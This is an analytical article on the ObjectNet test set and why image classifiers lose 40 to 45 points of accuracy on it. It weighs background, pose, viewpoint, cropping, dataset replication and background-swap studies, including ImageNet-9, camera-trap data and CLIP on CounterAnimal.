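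Another 20% came from places where many Mechanical Turk workers sit together, so the photographs would have shown the same few backgrounds repeatedly. In a further 10%, the object was in the wrong room or the picture contained a face or other private information, though the latter made up less than a quarter of a percentage point. MIT CSAIL recounts that some people also tried to help by putting labels on the objects or staging them against white backgrounds.

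The checkers had instructions to reject a photograph only if it clearly broke the rules. This leniency avoids the bias of ImageNet's majority votes, which favoured pictures that people recognise at once, but it risks letting wrong labels through. The team responds that workers did either nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong. An odd-looking photograph from a reliable worker therefore probably does show what its label says.

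### No training set, no tuning and a red border

ObjectNet has three unusual rules. The first is that it has no training set, because training and test images from the same source can share regularities that a large network can use even if people can't see them. The dataset-naming experiments suggest that this concern is justified.

The second rule forbids fine-tuning, which is training a finished network a little further on images from a new dataset. Fine-tuning is common, and a few images per class often raise accuracy a great deal. Barbu and colleagues suspect that much of this gain comes from learning the new dataset's biases, so the licence forbids using ObjectNet to tune the parameters of any model. The team broke this rule once, for an experiment on what makes the photographs difficult.

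The third rule concerns leaks. Test images that circulate on the web can end up in somebody's training set, and a network may then have seen the answers. This had already happened with ImageNet, which turned out to overlap with a popular collection of bird photographs. Every ObjectNet picture therefore has a red border one pixel wide, and the licence that Barbu and colleagues wrote requires anyone who posts a picture online to keep it. A person who finds a red-bordered image in a training collection can run a reverse image search to learn which test set it belongs to. Users must cut off the border before they test a model. (In the original files it is in fact two pixels wide.)

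The border helps people find a leak but can't prevent one. Cropping the picture also removes the border, so the scheme depends on people following the licence.

### The test on six networks

Barbu's team tested six networks, each among the best of its year: AlexNet (2012), VGG-19 (2014), ResNet-152 (2016), Inception-v4 (2017), and NASNet-A and PNASNet-5L (both 2018). All six were trained only on ImageNet, so the team used only the 113 ObjectNet classes that ImageNet also contains. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, counted 18,574 photographs in those classes. Borji also objects to Barbu's team calling these networks "object detectors". A detector finds where an object is, whereas these networks only name what is in the picture.

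A single ObjectNet class can correspond to several of ImageNet's finer classes. *Diffusion-TTA* (2023), a paper that tests classifiers on ObjectNet, counts any of the corresponding ImageNet labels as correct.

Every network did far worse on ObjectNet than on the same 113 classes in ImageNet. Both top-1 and top-5 accuracy fell by 40 to 45 percentage points. These classes are slightly harder than the average ImageNet class, but that does not explain the drop, because the comparison uses the same classes in both datasets.

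The paper gives the drop in accuracy as "40-45%", which could mean percentage points (the difference between the two accuracies) or a share of the original accuracy. MIT CSAIL states the drop in percentage points, from a high of 97% on ImageNet to 50–55% on ObjectNet. These must be top-5 figures, since no network in 2019 came near 97% with its first guess. A fall from 97% to 55% is 42 percentage points, or 43% of the original accuracy, so both calculations give nearly the same number for top-5 accuracy.

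For top-1 accuracy, a drop of 40 to 45 percentage points is much larger than a drop of 40 to 45 percent. ResNet-152 named 29% of the ObjectNet photographs correctly with its first guess. If it lost 40 to 45 points, it started at 69% to 74% and lost about 60% of its correct answers. From the same starting point, losing only 40% to 45% of its correct answers would have left it at around 40%.

Networks that did better on ImageNet also did better on ObjectNet, but the gap between the two scores showed no sign of closing over the six years. If the gap stayed constant while both scores rose, each point gained on ImageNet came with about one point on ObjectNet, so the progress of those years was not just a better fit to ImageNet's quirks. A network whose accuracy falls from 60% to 18% keeps 30% of its correct answers, while one that falls from 85% to 43% keeps about half. But the newer networks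 had not become less dependent on whatever separates the two datasets.

Barbu's team expected more data to bring diminishing returns and thought the next large gain might come from changes to the networks' architecture. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Meta trained on billions of captioned pictures. It reached 88.2% accuracy on the 113 classes by matching photographs to written class names.

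### Whether people find the photographs hard

A low score would mean little if the photographs were unrecognisable, so the team tried to keep ObjectNet easy in other ways, with objects near the centre of the picture and rarely hidden behind anything. In a preliminary check, seven people correctly identified the objects in the photographs about 95% of the time. The pictures that people consistently got wrong showed either an unusual example of the object or an uninformative view, such as a pencil pointed straight at the camera.

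Members of the same group later ran a much larger experiment, reported in *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023). They took 2,500 photographs each from ImageNet and ObjectNet, cropped them to the object and flashed them on a screen for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds. Participants then chose from 50 class names. Across about 200,000 answers, people did about equally well on both datasets. Twelve participants who came to the laboratory were almost always right when they had ten seconds to look.

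This is good evidence that people can recognise the objects in their odd poses. But the networks had a different task, because they received the whole photograph and had learned 1,000 labels. People saw cropped pictures, which removed clutter and spared them the work of finding the object. The controlled experiment still deserves more weight than Borji's judgement that many ObjectNet pictures are hard even for people. Borji based that judgement on an inspection of extreme cases, which he calls somewhat anecdotal.

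### What the controls leave open

ObjectNet covers only some of the kinds of objects in ImageNet. Each object had to be movable, safe to handle, found indoors, and neither very large nor very small. Workers also could not damage anything, so the images don't include objects such as smashed plates. Because ObjectNet did not test networks on animals, vehicles or buildings, we don't know whether they would lose as much accuracy on those.

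Pose is the least exact of the three controls. Workers could match a requested pose to within about 20 degrees, depending on the axis, and the dataset records the requested pose, which may differ from the one in the picture. Some objects are also harder to turn than others. A worker can lay a hammer in almost any direction, but balancing a bicycle on its handlebars takes effort. If some workers give up, more of the bicycles in the dataset will be upright, and pose will still predict the label slightly. Clothes and other soft objects can face the requested way but be folded in any manner.

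The app chose rooms and poses at random for the photographs the team requested, but the team threw away about half of those it received. The rooms and poses that remain may be less evenly spread than the ones the app drew, for instance if people were more likely to photograph a screen when asked for an awkward object. The team acknowledges that rejections can skew the distribution. It also did not control where in a room the object stood or how much lay around it.

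ObjectNet did not control for other correlations. Some kinds of object come mostly in certain colours, and some are more likely than others to be held. Barbu and colleagues list both, and add that they can't guarantee to cover the full range of shapes and textures in any class. Naming the faces of the box also introduced a small bias, since a worker asked to turn the front of a chair towards the wall will prefer a chair with an obvious front.

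These remaining correlations matter less in a test set than in a training set, because no network can learn them from ObjectNet. They can help a network only if its training photographs contain the same correlations. For example, if bananas are yellow in both datasets, a network that recognises them by colour can still do so on ObjectNet, and its drop in accuracy understates how much it depends on colour.

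Differences that the team did not intend can instead make the drop in accuracy larger. ObjectNet's pictures were taken with phones, often in poor indoor light, while ImageNet's come from the web. Many of ObjectNet's pictures were also taken outside the United States, where, as MIT CSAIL notes, ripe oranges may be green and bananas come in other sizes. If a network fails to recognize a green orange on a bathroom floor, the cause may be the unusual background or a lack of green oranges in its training data.

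## How much of the ObjectNet drop the three biases explain

Barbu and colleagues attribute the drop to their controls for background, viewpoint and pose. They support this with two experiments on ResNet-152, which named 29% of the photographs correctly. In the first, they compared its accuracy across rooms, camera angles and poses, and in the second, they retrained part of it on ObjectNet.

### Accuracy by room, viewpoint and pose

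ObjectNet records the room, viewpoint and pose that the app requested for each photograph. A network that ignored the room would do about equally well in all four rooms. To see whether the room affected ResNet-152, the team computed its accuracy on each class in each room. On average, accuracy was 15 percentage points higher in a class's best room than in its worst. The same comparison gave a gap of 20 points for pose and 15 for viewpoint.

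Sorting within each class preserves effects that averaging each room across all classes would cancel out. For example, kitchens might help with plates and bedrooms with pillows.

The three biases explain roughly 25 points of the 40-to-45-point drop, if their effects simply add up. The three gaps total 50 points, but each runs from the worst setting to the best, and a typical ObjectNet photograph is somewhere in the middle. Going from an average setting to the best one recovers roughly half of each gap, or 7.5 + 10 + 7.5 = 25 points. ResNet-152 would then rise from 29% to 54%, still 15 to 20 points below the 69% to 74% it reached on the same classes in ImageNet.

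Barbu's team nevertheless report, without giving a figure, that accuracy mostly returns to ImageNet levels on the better-performing conditions alone. The effects may reinforce one another, in which case 25 points is too low. But choosing conditions by their results is risky. Each class has about 164 photographs spread over 600 combinations of settings, so nearly every combination has one photograph or none. Picking the best combinations for a class would therefore mostly mean picking the photographs that the network got right.

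### How much of each gap is chance

A milder form of the same problem affects the gaps themselves, because sorting produces a gap even when the setting makes no difference. Suppose ResNet-152 has a 29% chance of naming any photograph correctly, whatever the room. An average class has 41 photographs per room, and the accuracy measured on 41 photographs varies by chance with a standard deviation of

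√(0.29 × 0.71 / 41) = 0.071, or 7.1 percentage points.

The highest of four such measurements is on average 2.06 standard deviations above the lowest, a gap of 14.6 points. For the three viewpoints, with 55 photographs each, the standard deviation is 6.1 points and the average gap is 1.69 standard deviations, or 10.4 points. Averaging over 113 classes doesn't remove these gaps, because sorting puts the room that scored highest by chance first in every class.

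Chance produces somewhat smaller gaps when classes differ in difficulty, because accuracies near 0% or 100% vary less. ResNet-152 correctly classified 60% to 80% of plungers, safety pins and drills, but less than 5% of French presses, pitchers and plates. If class accuracies average 29% with a standard deviation of 20 points, the gaps expected from chance shrink to about 13 points for rooms and 9 for viewpoints.

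Real and chance differences combine roughly as independent errors do, so their squares add to the square of the reported gap. The real gap is therefore about √(reported² − chance²).

| Setting | Reported gap | Gap from chance alone | Estimated real gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 15 points | 13 to 15 | 3 to 8 |
| Three viewpoints | 15 points | 9 to 10 | 11 to 12 |

The estimate for rooms is sensitive to rounding. If the reported 15 was rounded from 14, the real gap could be zero, and if it was rounded from 16, the gap could be 10. Most of the viewpoint gap remains either way.

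The calculation doesn't work for pose, because an average class has only three or four photographs for each of the 50 poses. Sorting 50 groups that small would produce a gap of well over 50 points by chance. The reported 20 points must therefore come from broader groups of poses or from another way of averaging, which the paper doesn't describe. Barbu's team warn that some classes have no photographs for some poses because the checkers rejected them.

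All this weakens the evidence that the room matters, but it doesn't show that the background is harmless. The total drop is measured without any sorting, so this kind of chance can't explain it. The four rooms are also a crude measure of background. A cluttered floor could lower accuracy equally in a kitchen and a bedroom, which would produce no gap between rooms.

A better test would use half of each class's photographs to rank the rooms and the other half to measure the gap. A room that came first by luck would have no advantage in the second half. One could also shuffle the room labels many times to see how large a gap chance alone produces. The annotations that Barbu's team released for each photograph make both tests possible.

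### What fine-tuning shows

In the second experiment, the team retrained only the last layer of ResNet-152, which turns the features computed by the earlier layers into scores for the labels. The model's top-1 accuracy on the 113 shared classes rose from 29% to 39% with 8 photographs per class, 45% with 16, and 50% with 64. With all 313 classes, it reached 23%, 28% and 31% for the same numbers of photographs.

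In an earlier survey of 11 other datasets, 8 images per class raised accuracy by about 37 points. The team take the smaller gain on ObjectNet as a sign that it has few biases for a network to learn, which is plausible.

The comparison with other datasets is rough, however. In the survey, the network seems to have started with one example of each new class, so much of the 37-point gain came from learning the classes for the first time. ResNet-152 had less to gain because it had already trained on over a thousand photographs of most of the shared classes. The retrained layer also presumably chose among 113 labels instead of ImageNet's 1,000, so part of the rise from 29% to 39% may come from having fewer wrong labels to choose from.

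The experiment does show that the features themselves are inadequate. A new last layer can weigh the existing features differently but can't create new ones, and with 64 examples per class it still got half the photographs wrong. Unusual poses could cause this, but so could small objects, blur or several objects in one picture.

### Cropping to the object

Borji (2020) proposed in *ObjectNet Dataset* that clutter causes much of the drop. ImageNet photographs usually show one object close up, while many ObjectNet photographs show several objects in part of a room. A network may then name an object other than the labelled one, and using top-5 accuracy helps only if the labelled object is among the five most prominent.

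To test this, Borji drew a box by hand around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 photographs of the shared classes and ran six networks on the boxed area alone. If several objects of the same class stood together, such as chairs around a table, the box included all of them. Accuracy was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than in Borji's own runs on the whole photographs. For bananas, it rose from 26.9% to 70.3%.

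The gain from cropping was smaller when measured against the published results, at 10 to 15 points, because Borji's own runs on whole photographs scored lower than those of Barbu's team. Borji did not have the original code, and the scores differed perhaps because the original test combined predictions from several altered copies of each picture. In the 2021 version of the analysis, Borji generously assumes that cropping would add 30 points to the best published results, and concludes that a gap of at least 15 points would remain. If cropping adds only 10 to 15 points, the remaining gap is 25 to 35.

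These estimates compare cropped ObjectNet photographs with whole ImageNet ones. The viewing-time study by Mayo and colleagues allows a fairer comparison because they cropped both sets to the object and tested dozens of networks on the same pictures people saw. With 50 possible labels, ResNet-152 scored 90.3% on ImageNet and 64.5% on ObjectNet, a gap of 26 points. VGG-19, an older network, had a gap of 31 points.

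The study probably understates the gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet scores, because the researchers used every available ImageNet test photograph for their 50 classes but chose ObjectNet photographs in which the cropped object was centred and clear. They also tuned the networks to the 50 classes with images from ImageNet's training and validation sets, and their description doesn't make clear whether these included some of the test pictures. If they did, the ImageNet scores are too high, which would overstate the gap. This effect can't have been large for ResNet-152, which still misclassified about one ImageNet picture in ten after 90 passes through the tuning images.

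The best evidence that the cropped photographs are usable comes from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and text from the internet. Its ViT-L/14 version, which did not go through the tuning, scored 92.1% on ImageNet and 85.8% on ObjectNet. Borji found several mislabelled pictures, but wrong labels would lower CLIP's score as much as ResNet-152's, so they can explain only a small part of ResNet-152's 26 points.

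### Clutter, object size and where to look

Cropping removes other objects and most of the background, makes the labelled object larger in the network's input, and shows the network where the object is. If a network misclassifies a banana because of the bathroom around it, cropping will help, and the improvement will look like the result of removing clutter. Borji's gains therefore can't all count against the explanation that Barbu's team gave.

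Clutter, in the sense of more objects per picture, may be a weaker cause of the drop than it seems. In 2020, Borji had the impression that ObjectNet's pictures contained more objects than ImageNet's but had not counted them. *ImageNet-Hard* counted them with a program that searched each picture for 1,203 kinds of object. For the classes the two datasets share, ObjectNet's photographs contained more objects, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.02 and 0.04 at two settings of the program). With thousands of photographs, even a small difference usually gives a far lower p-value. For ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that a network had misclassified, the same test gave a p-value below 10⁻²³⁰.

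Objects can also block each other. Borji noticed many photographs in which a hand covered part of the object, such as a sock or a shovel. In preliminary experiments for *Growing ObjectNet*, Mayo and colleagues found that networks adapt fairly easily to obstructions pasted into a picture but not to real ones.

Object size matters because most of these networks take a small square image as input, often 224 by 224 pixels. The usual preparation shrinks a photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then cuts the square from the middle. ObjectNet's phone photographs have aspect ratios of 2:3 or 9:16, so the square keeps 51% or 43% of the picture, respectively. An object near the centre usually stays in the square, but it may be only a few dozen pixels wide, and a long object such as a broom can have both ends cut off.

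*ImageNet-Hard* tested how much of the drop depends on framing by making 324 versions of every picture, using 36 zoom levels at nine positions. A picture counted as correct if the network classified at least one version correctly. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a smaller relative of ResNet-152, rose from 75.8% to 96.8% on ImageNet and from 36.2% to 76.8% on ObjectNet. The gap between the datasets fell from 40 percentage points to 20.

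This test is very lenient, since 324 different guesses could cover every class in ObjectNet. Scores close to 100% also leave less room for a gap, so the failures are more informative than the successes. Even with 324 attempts, ResNet-50 never correctly named the object in 23% of the ObjectNet photographs, compared with 3% for ImageNet. Poor framing can't be the only reason for these failures.

The gains also depend on knowing which version of an image to use. When the researchers averaged a network's predictions over many zoomed-in versions, without using the correct answer to choose among them, one network's accuracy on ObjectNet rose by 3 points and ResNet-50's fell by 2. But zooming in on the centre helped all five ImageNet-trained networks, because ObjectNet's objects tend to be there. It hurt CLIP, which did best at the standard zoom, possibly because it needs some of the surroundings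 to recognise an object.

One might expect object detectors to cope better, since they learn to find objects as well as name them. Borji (2022), in *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection*, tested two detectors on 5,875 boxed ObjectNet photographs from 29 classes. Both had trained on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with many objects. Their average precision was 51.2 and 49.1 on COCO but only 23.9 and 20.3 on ObjectNet. By COCO's definition nearly all the ObjectNet objects were large, which suggests that size was not the main problem for these detectors. (COCO defines size by the number of pixels, so an object in a sharp phone photograph can count as large and still fill little of the picture.)

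The true drop is probably smaller than the measured drop. Each ObjectNet photograph had a box around only one object, so a detector lost points for correctly finding a second one.

### Collecting ImageNet a second time

Some loss of accuracy may come with any new test set, even one built to match the original. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the process used to make ImageNet as closely as they could. They searched Flickr for pictures from about the same years, gave Mechanical Turk workers the original instructions, and selected 10,000 new test photographs. The resulting test set, ImageNetV2, was not designed to include unusual poses or backgrounds, yet accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points for most of the networks they tested.

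| Network | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 |
| PNASNet-5L | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

The ObjectNet test also included all four networks. ResNet-152's accuracy fell about a quarter as much on a dataset built to replicate ImageNet as it did on ObjectNet.

Recht's team considered three explanations. Chance in the choice of 10,000 photographs accounts for about 1 point at most. A second possibility was that years of competition had fitted networks to the particular pictures in the old test set. In that case, later networks should have gained less on the new pictures than on the old. They gained slightly more, as a straight line through the results shows:

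accuracy on ImageNetV2 = 1.11 × accuracy on ImageNet − 20.2

The remaining explanation was a difference between the two sets of pictures. The team concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, and showed that using only the easiest candidates recovered almost exactly the original accuracies.

Recht's team tried to make the new photographs no harder than the originals by matching the two sets on selection frequency, the share of workers who agree that a picture shows the named object. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) explain in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* why the matching failed. About ten workers judged each picture, so the measured frequency depended partly on chance. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a pool has 900 weak pictures, which half of all workers would accept, and 100 strong ones, which nine in ten would accept. If ten workers judge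 each picture, about 49 weak pictures and 93 strong ones will get at least eight votes. About a third of the high-scoring pictures are then weak ones that scored well by chance. ImageNet's own pictures had already passed a selection, so fewer of their high scores were due to chance.

Engstrom's team use a simplified model to work out how the error depends on n, the number of workers per picture. In the model, a share n/(n + α + β) of the new test set has the intended distribution of selection frequencies, and the rest has the unfiltered pool's distribution. Here α and β describe the pool's spread. With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 29% of the new set is in effect unfiltered.

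This is the same statistical problem as in the room comparison, where sorting by a noisy measurement made chance look like an effect. To avoid it, Engstrom's team had 40 new workers judge each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, although the original measurements had put ImageNetV2 slightly ahead. After the team corrected for this, only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, plus or minus 1.5.

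Recht's and Engstrom's teams agree on most points, including that the new pictures are harder and that accuracy is very sensitive to how strictly people select them. But Recht's team interpret the drop in accuracy as evidence that networks generalise poorly even to a careful copy of the test set, while Engstrom's team trace about two thirds of it to an error in the copying.

ObjectNet's checkers were deliberately lenient, whereas ImageNet accepted pictures by vote. This looser selection alone could lower classifiers' accuracy on ObjectNet by 10 points or more, unless its photographs are no harder for people to recognize than ImageNet's.

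### Matching photographs by human difficulty

The seven annotators who reached about 95% were asked which objects were present in a scene. Their result is good evidence that people can recognise the objects, but it doesn't show that they would pick out the labelled one first. Someone who lists a table, a cup and a banana has found the banana, but a network judged by top-1 accuracy gets only one answer.

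The viewing-time study avoids this problem by cropping. Its online participants were right about 90% of the time when given ten seconds to look, somewhat less often than those in the laboratory. Mayo and colleagues also measured each photograph's minimum viewing time, the shortest flash after which at least half the participants chose the right name. ImageNet and ObjectNet had very similar distributions of difficulty, with few hard pictures in either. The viewing times allow a network's accuracy to be compared on pictures that people find equally hard. The figures below are for ResNet-152.

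| Minimum viewing time | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 milliseconds | 93.8% | 85.5% | 8 |
| 50 milliseconds | 96.4% | 83.8% | 13 |
| 100 milliseconds | 93.7% | 68.7% | 25 |
| 150 milliseconds | 86.8% | 60.4% | 26 |
| 250 milliseconds | 78.5% | 46.0% | 33 |
| 10 seconds | 72.7% | 30.7% | 42 |

The gap remains at every level of human difficulty and is five times as large for the hardest pictures as for the easiest. It should disappear at equal difficulty if ObjectNet's pictures were simply harder in the way ImageNetV2's are, so something about them reduces the network's accuracy much more than people's.

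The pictures that take people longest to recognize tend to show unusual examples, poor light or partly hidden objects. Mayo's team looked for a more exact description in existing human annotations of ImageNet, which record properties such as pose, lighting and obstruction. None of the 16 properties explained the viewing times. So we can't tell from the table whether the growing gap comes from pose or from something else that makes a picture unusual.

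### Dividing up the drop

About a third of ResNet-152's drop of 40 to 45 points depends on framing. Cropping the pictures raises accuracy by 10 to 15 points over the published results, and in the comparison that uses cropped pictures and a shorter list of labels, the gap is 26 points. This third includes the effects of clutter and small objects, as well as an unknown share of the background's effect, because cropping also removes the background.

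The accuracy drop that remains after cropping can't come from other objects elsewhere in the room. Wrong labels explain little of it, as CLIP's score shows, and so does general difficulty, since people did equally well on both sets. Viewpoint and pose are the strongest candidates, because cropping doesn't change them and people cope with them easily. But cropping also preserves dim light, phone-camera blur and unfamiliar object designs, and none of the ObjectNet experiments described here separates the effects of these from the effect of pose.

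The comparison by setting gives a lower figure. After correcting for chance, half the gap is 2 to 4 points for rooms and about 6 for viewpoints. Half the reported gap for pose adds 10, if one accepts it without that correction. The total is 18 to 20 points, somewhat less than half of the drop, and excludes any loss of accuracy that is the same in every setting. If pose and viewpoint instead explain nearly all of the drop that remains after cropping, and background explains part of what cropping removes, the three biases account for more than 60% of the drop.

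Barbu's team were therefore probably right that the three biases are a major cause of the drop, but the total drop doesn't measure their effect alone. The evidence is consistent with the biases explaining anywhere from under half to about two thirds of it, though the lower end depends on an uncertain figure for pose. Narrowing that range would require photographs in which only one property changes at a time, such as the same mug in the same pose against two different backgrounds.

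## What backgrounds contribute to recognition

Software can move an object from one photograph to another without changing the object's pose or the camera angle. This makes the background easier to study in isolation than pose or viewpoint, because changing either of those usually also changes which part of the object is visible.

### Cutting objects out of ImageNet

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built a test of this kind called ImageNet-9. They merged 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. They did this because they needed pictures with a box marked around the object, and ImageNet has too few of those to keep the original classes. They used a program called GrabCut to trace the outline of each object, then checked the test pictures by hand and discarded those where the program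 had missed the object or kept much of the background.

They made seven altered versions of the pictures, with 450 test pictures per class. The accuracies below are for a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs of the nine classes. Random guessing would score 11.1%.

| Version | Object | Background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | Cut out and pasted | From a random picture of the same class | 89.9% |
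| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black | 84.1% |
| Mixed-Rand | Cut out and pasted | From a random class | 75.6% |
| Mixed-Next | Cut out and pasted | From the next class on the list | 71.2% |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Unchanged | 55.8% |
| Only-BG-T | Covered with strips of background | Unchanged | 43.6% |
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle | Unchanged | 34.0% |

Between the original pictures and those with random backgrounds, accuracy falls by 20.7 points. Some of that loss may have nothing to do with what the background shows, because cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old surroundings. Xiao and colleagues therefore compared two versions that both involve pasting:

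background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

For this network, the gap is 89.9 − 75.6 = 14.3 points. The network loses the other 6.4 points even when the new background comes from the right class.

Choosing the background's class at random is a control, like ObjectNet's random rooms. One background in nine will match the object's class by chance, so the gap slightly understates how much a wrong background lowers accuracy. Without those matches, accuracy would be (75.6 − 89.9/9) ÷ (8/9) = 73.8%, or 16 points below Mixed-Same.

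The gap between accuracy on backgrounds of the right class and accuracy on random backgrounds was 6 to 14 points for five networks trained on all of ImageNet, and 13 to 22 points for five trained only on the nine classes. The smaller gaps may not mean that training on ImageNet makes a network less dependent on backgrounds. ResNet-50 was trained both ways, and its two versions did about equally well on random backgrounds, at 76.3% and 75.6%. The ImageNet version had a smaller gap, 6.0 points, mainly because it did worse on backgrounds of the right class (82.3% against 89.9%).

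Xiao's team tested whether finer classes or more training pictures could explain the difference. Training on 144 classes instead of nine narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points, and extra pictures had little effect, so they left the question open. The number of available labels may be part of the explanation. A network with 1,000 labels can label a bird on a lake "lakeside", which is presumably wrong in both versions of the test and so adds nothing to the gap. A network with nine labels that relies on the lake has to guess something like "bird" or "fish", which will more often be right when the background matches. If so, the smaller gap understates how much the ImageNet-trained networks use backgrounds.

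Backgrounds alone carry a lot of information. Networks trained only on pictures with the object blanked out classified 42% to 49% of the original photographs correctly. A little of this may come from the size of the blanked area, since a large black rectangle suggests a large object. A network trained only on objects against black still classified about 23% of the background-only pictures correctly.

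The team also looked for the most misleading background for each object. For 87.5% of objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst-case figure, because one misleading background among the many tried is enough for an object to count. On a random background, the ResNet-50 in the table is wrong about a quarter of the time. But some backgrounds are misleading for many objects. One, taken from a picture of an insect, made the network classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects.

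Another of their figures probably overstates how much networks rely on backgrounds. A network trained on a smaller set of pictures needed the background for 35% of the test images, meaning that it classified the original correctly but failed when the object was on a random background. Pasting objects onto backgrounds of the right class lowered the same network's accuracy by 12 percentage points, so part of the 35% must come from the pasting or from the loss of the image's original background.

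### More accurate networks

Among the five networks trained on the nine classes, the more accurate ones got more information from backgrounds and were also less affected when the backgrounds were wrong.

| Accuracy on original pictures | Accuracy on backgrounds alone (tiled version) | Background gap |
|---|---|---|
| 86.7% | 41.5% | 22.0 |
| 95.7% | 43.6% | 17.3 |
| 96.3% | 43.6% | 14.3 |
| 97.2% | 45.1% | 12.6 |
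| 97.6% | 45.7% | 13.0 |

This is possible because a better network also gets better at recognizing the object. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a weak network is right 60% of the time from the background alone and 80% of the time from the object alone. The log-odds are 0.4 and 1.4, so the object outweighs the background by 1.0. In a better network, the figures might be 70% and 95%, with log-odds of 0.8 and 2.9. The background now counts for twice as much as before, but the object outweighs it by 2.1, so a misleading background changes fewer answers.

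The trend is less regular among the networks trained on ImageNet. ResNet-50 had the smallest gap of the five, although two of the others were more accurate. Still, Xiao and colleagues found the same overall trend in these networks, which is good evidence that progress on ImageNet between 2012 and 2020 did not come mainly from exploiting backgrounds.

### Cameras that never move

Wildlife photographs from camera traps offer a way to test the same weakness with real photographs. A camera trap is a fixed camera that takes pictures when it senses heat or movement. No photographer chooses the angle or the moment, and the background hardly changes between pictures from the same camera.

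Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used 57,868 pictures from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest, labelled with 15 kinds of animal. They kept to one region so that the surroundings would change while the species stayed the same. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on even-day pictures from ten of the cameras, then tested it on odd-day pictures from the same ten and on pictures from nine cameras not used in training.

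| Input | Error at known locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

A shortcut could explain the worse performance at new locations. Each location has its own mix of species, so a network can learn to link the rocks and bushes in a camera's view with the most common animal there. Beery and colleagues doubt that a different overall mix of species caused the loss, because the mix was similar across the known and new locations.

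Cropping cut the loss at new locations from 22 points to 11, so the background probably matters. But errors were still more than twice as common at new locations as at known ones. A crop keeps some of the background around the animal, as well as the lighting, the camera's angle and the type of flash. The results at known locations may also be somewhat inflated, since the same animal can walk past the same camera on consecutive days.

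More training pictures from the same ten places hardly helped. Accuracy on cropped animals at new locations was 80.6% with a quarter of the training pictures, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. The team estimated that the network needed 10,000 examples of a species to do as well at new locations as it did at known ones with 500. Location affected finding an animal much less than naming it. The average precision of two detectors fell only from about 77 to about 71 at new locations.

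Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) write in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* that accuracy sometimes collapses when a classifier is used in another region, because the backgrounds are new and some species were missing from the training pictures. *WildIng* (2026) proposes a model meant to cope with this change of region, and evaluates it on pictures from the African savanna and from the deserts and woodlands of the southwestern United States.

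### CLIP and animals in uncommon places

People mostly use CLIP and similar models for zero-shot classification, which means matching a picture to written class names without training on labelled examples of those classes. The captions used to train these models often mention the background as well as the animal, as in "polar bear on the ice", and the training data doesn't specify which part of the picture each word describes. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022) used CLIP to label each part of a picture separately. The labelled regions overlapped with outlines drawn by people by 16.4% on average, compared with 50.8% for a version of CLIP modified to retain information about where things are.

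Tests such as ImageNet-9 draw on ImageNet, so they might miss biases CLIP picked up from the web. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built a test called CounterAnimal around CLIP's own failures. They collected 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings, removed unclear ones and sorted the rest by background, such as snow, grass or sky. They then ran one CLIP model on the sorted photographs. If its accuracy on an animal differed by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds, they kept the background with the highest accuracy as the "easy" group and the one with the lowest as the "hard" group. The finished test covers 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

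The CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. For vultures, its accuracy was 87.8% in the sky and 41.8% in trees. Other models had trouble with the hard photographs too. (In the names below, the letter after "ViT" gives the size of the network, B for base and L for large, and the number is the width in pixels of the patches into which it divides a picture.)

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
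|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used to choose the photographs) | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's collection | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's collection | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

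Larger CLIP models and those trained on carefully filtered pictures lost less accuracy, while simply adding more training pictures made little difference. MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, which connect CLIP's image network to a language model, lost 8 and 10 points when choosing among 20 names. But they started at only 48% and 40%, so they had less accuracy to lose.

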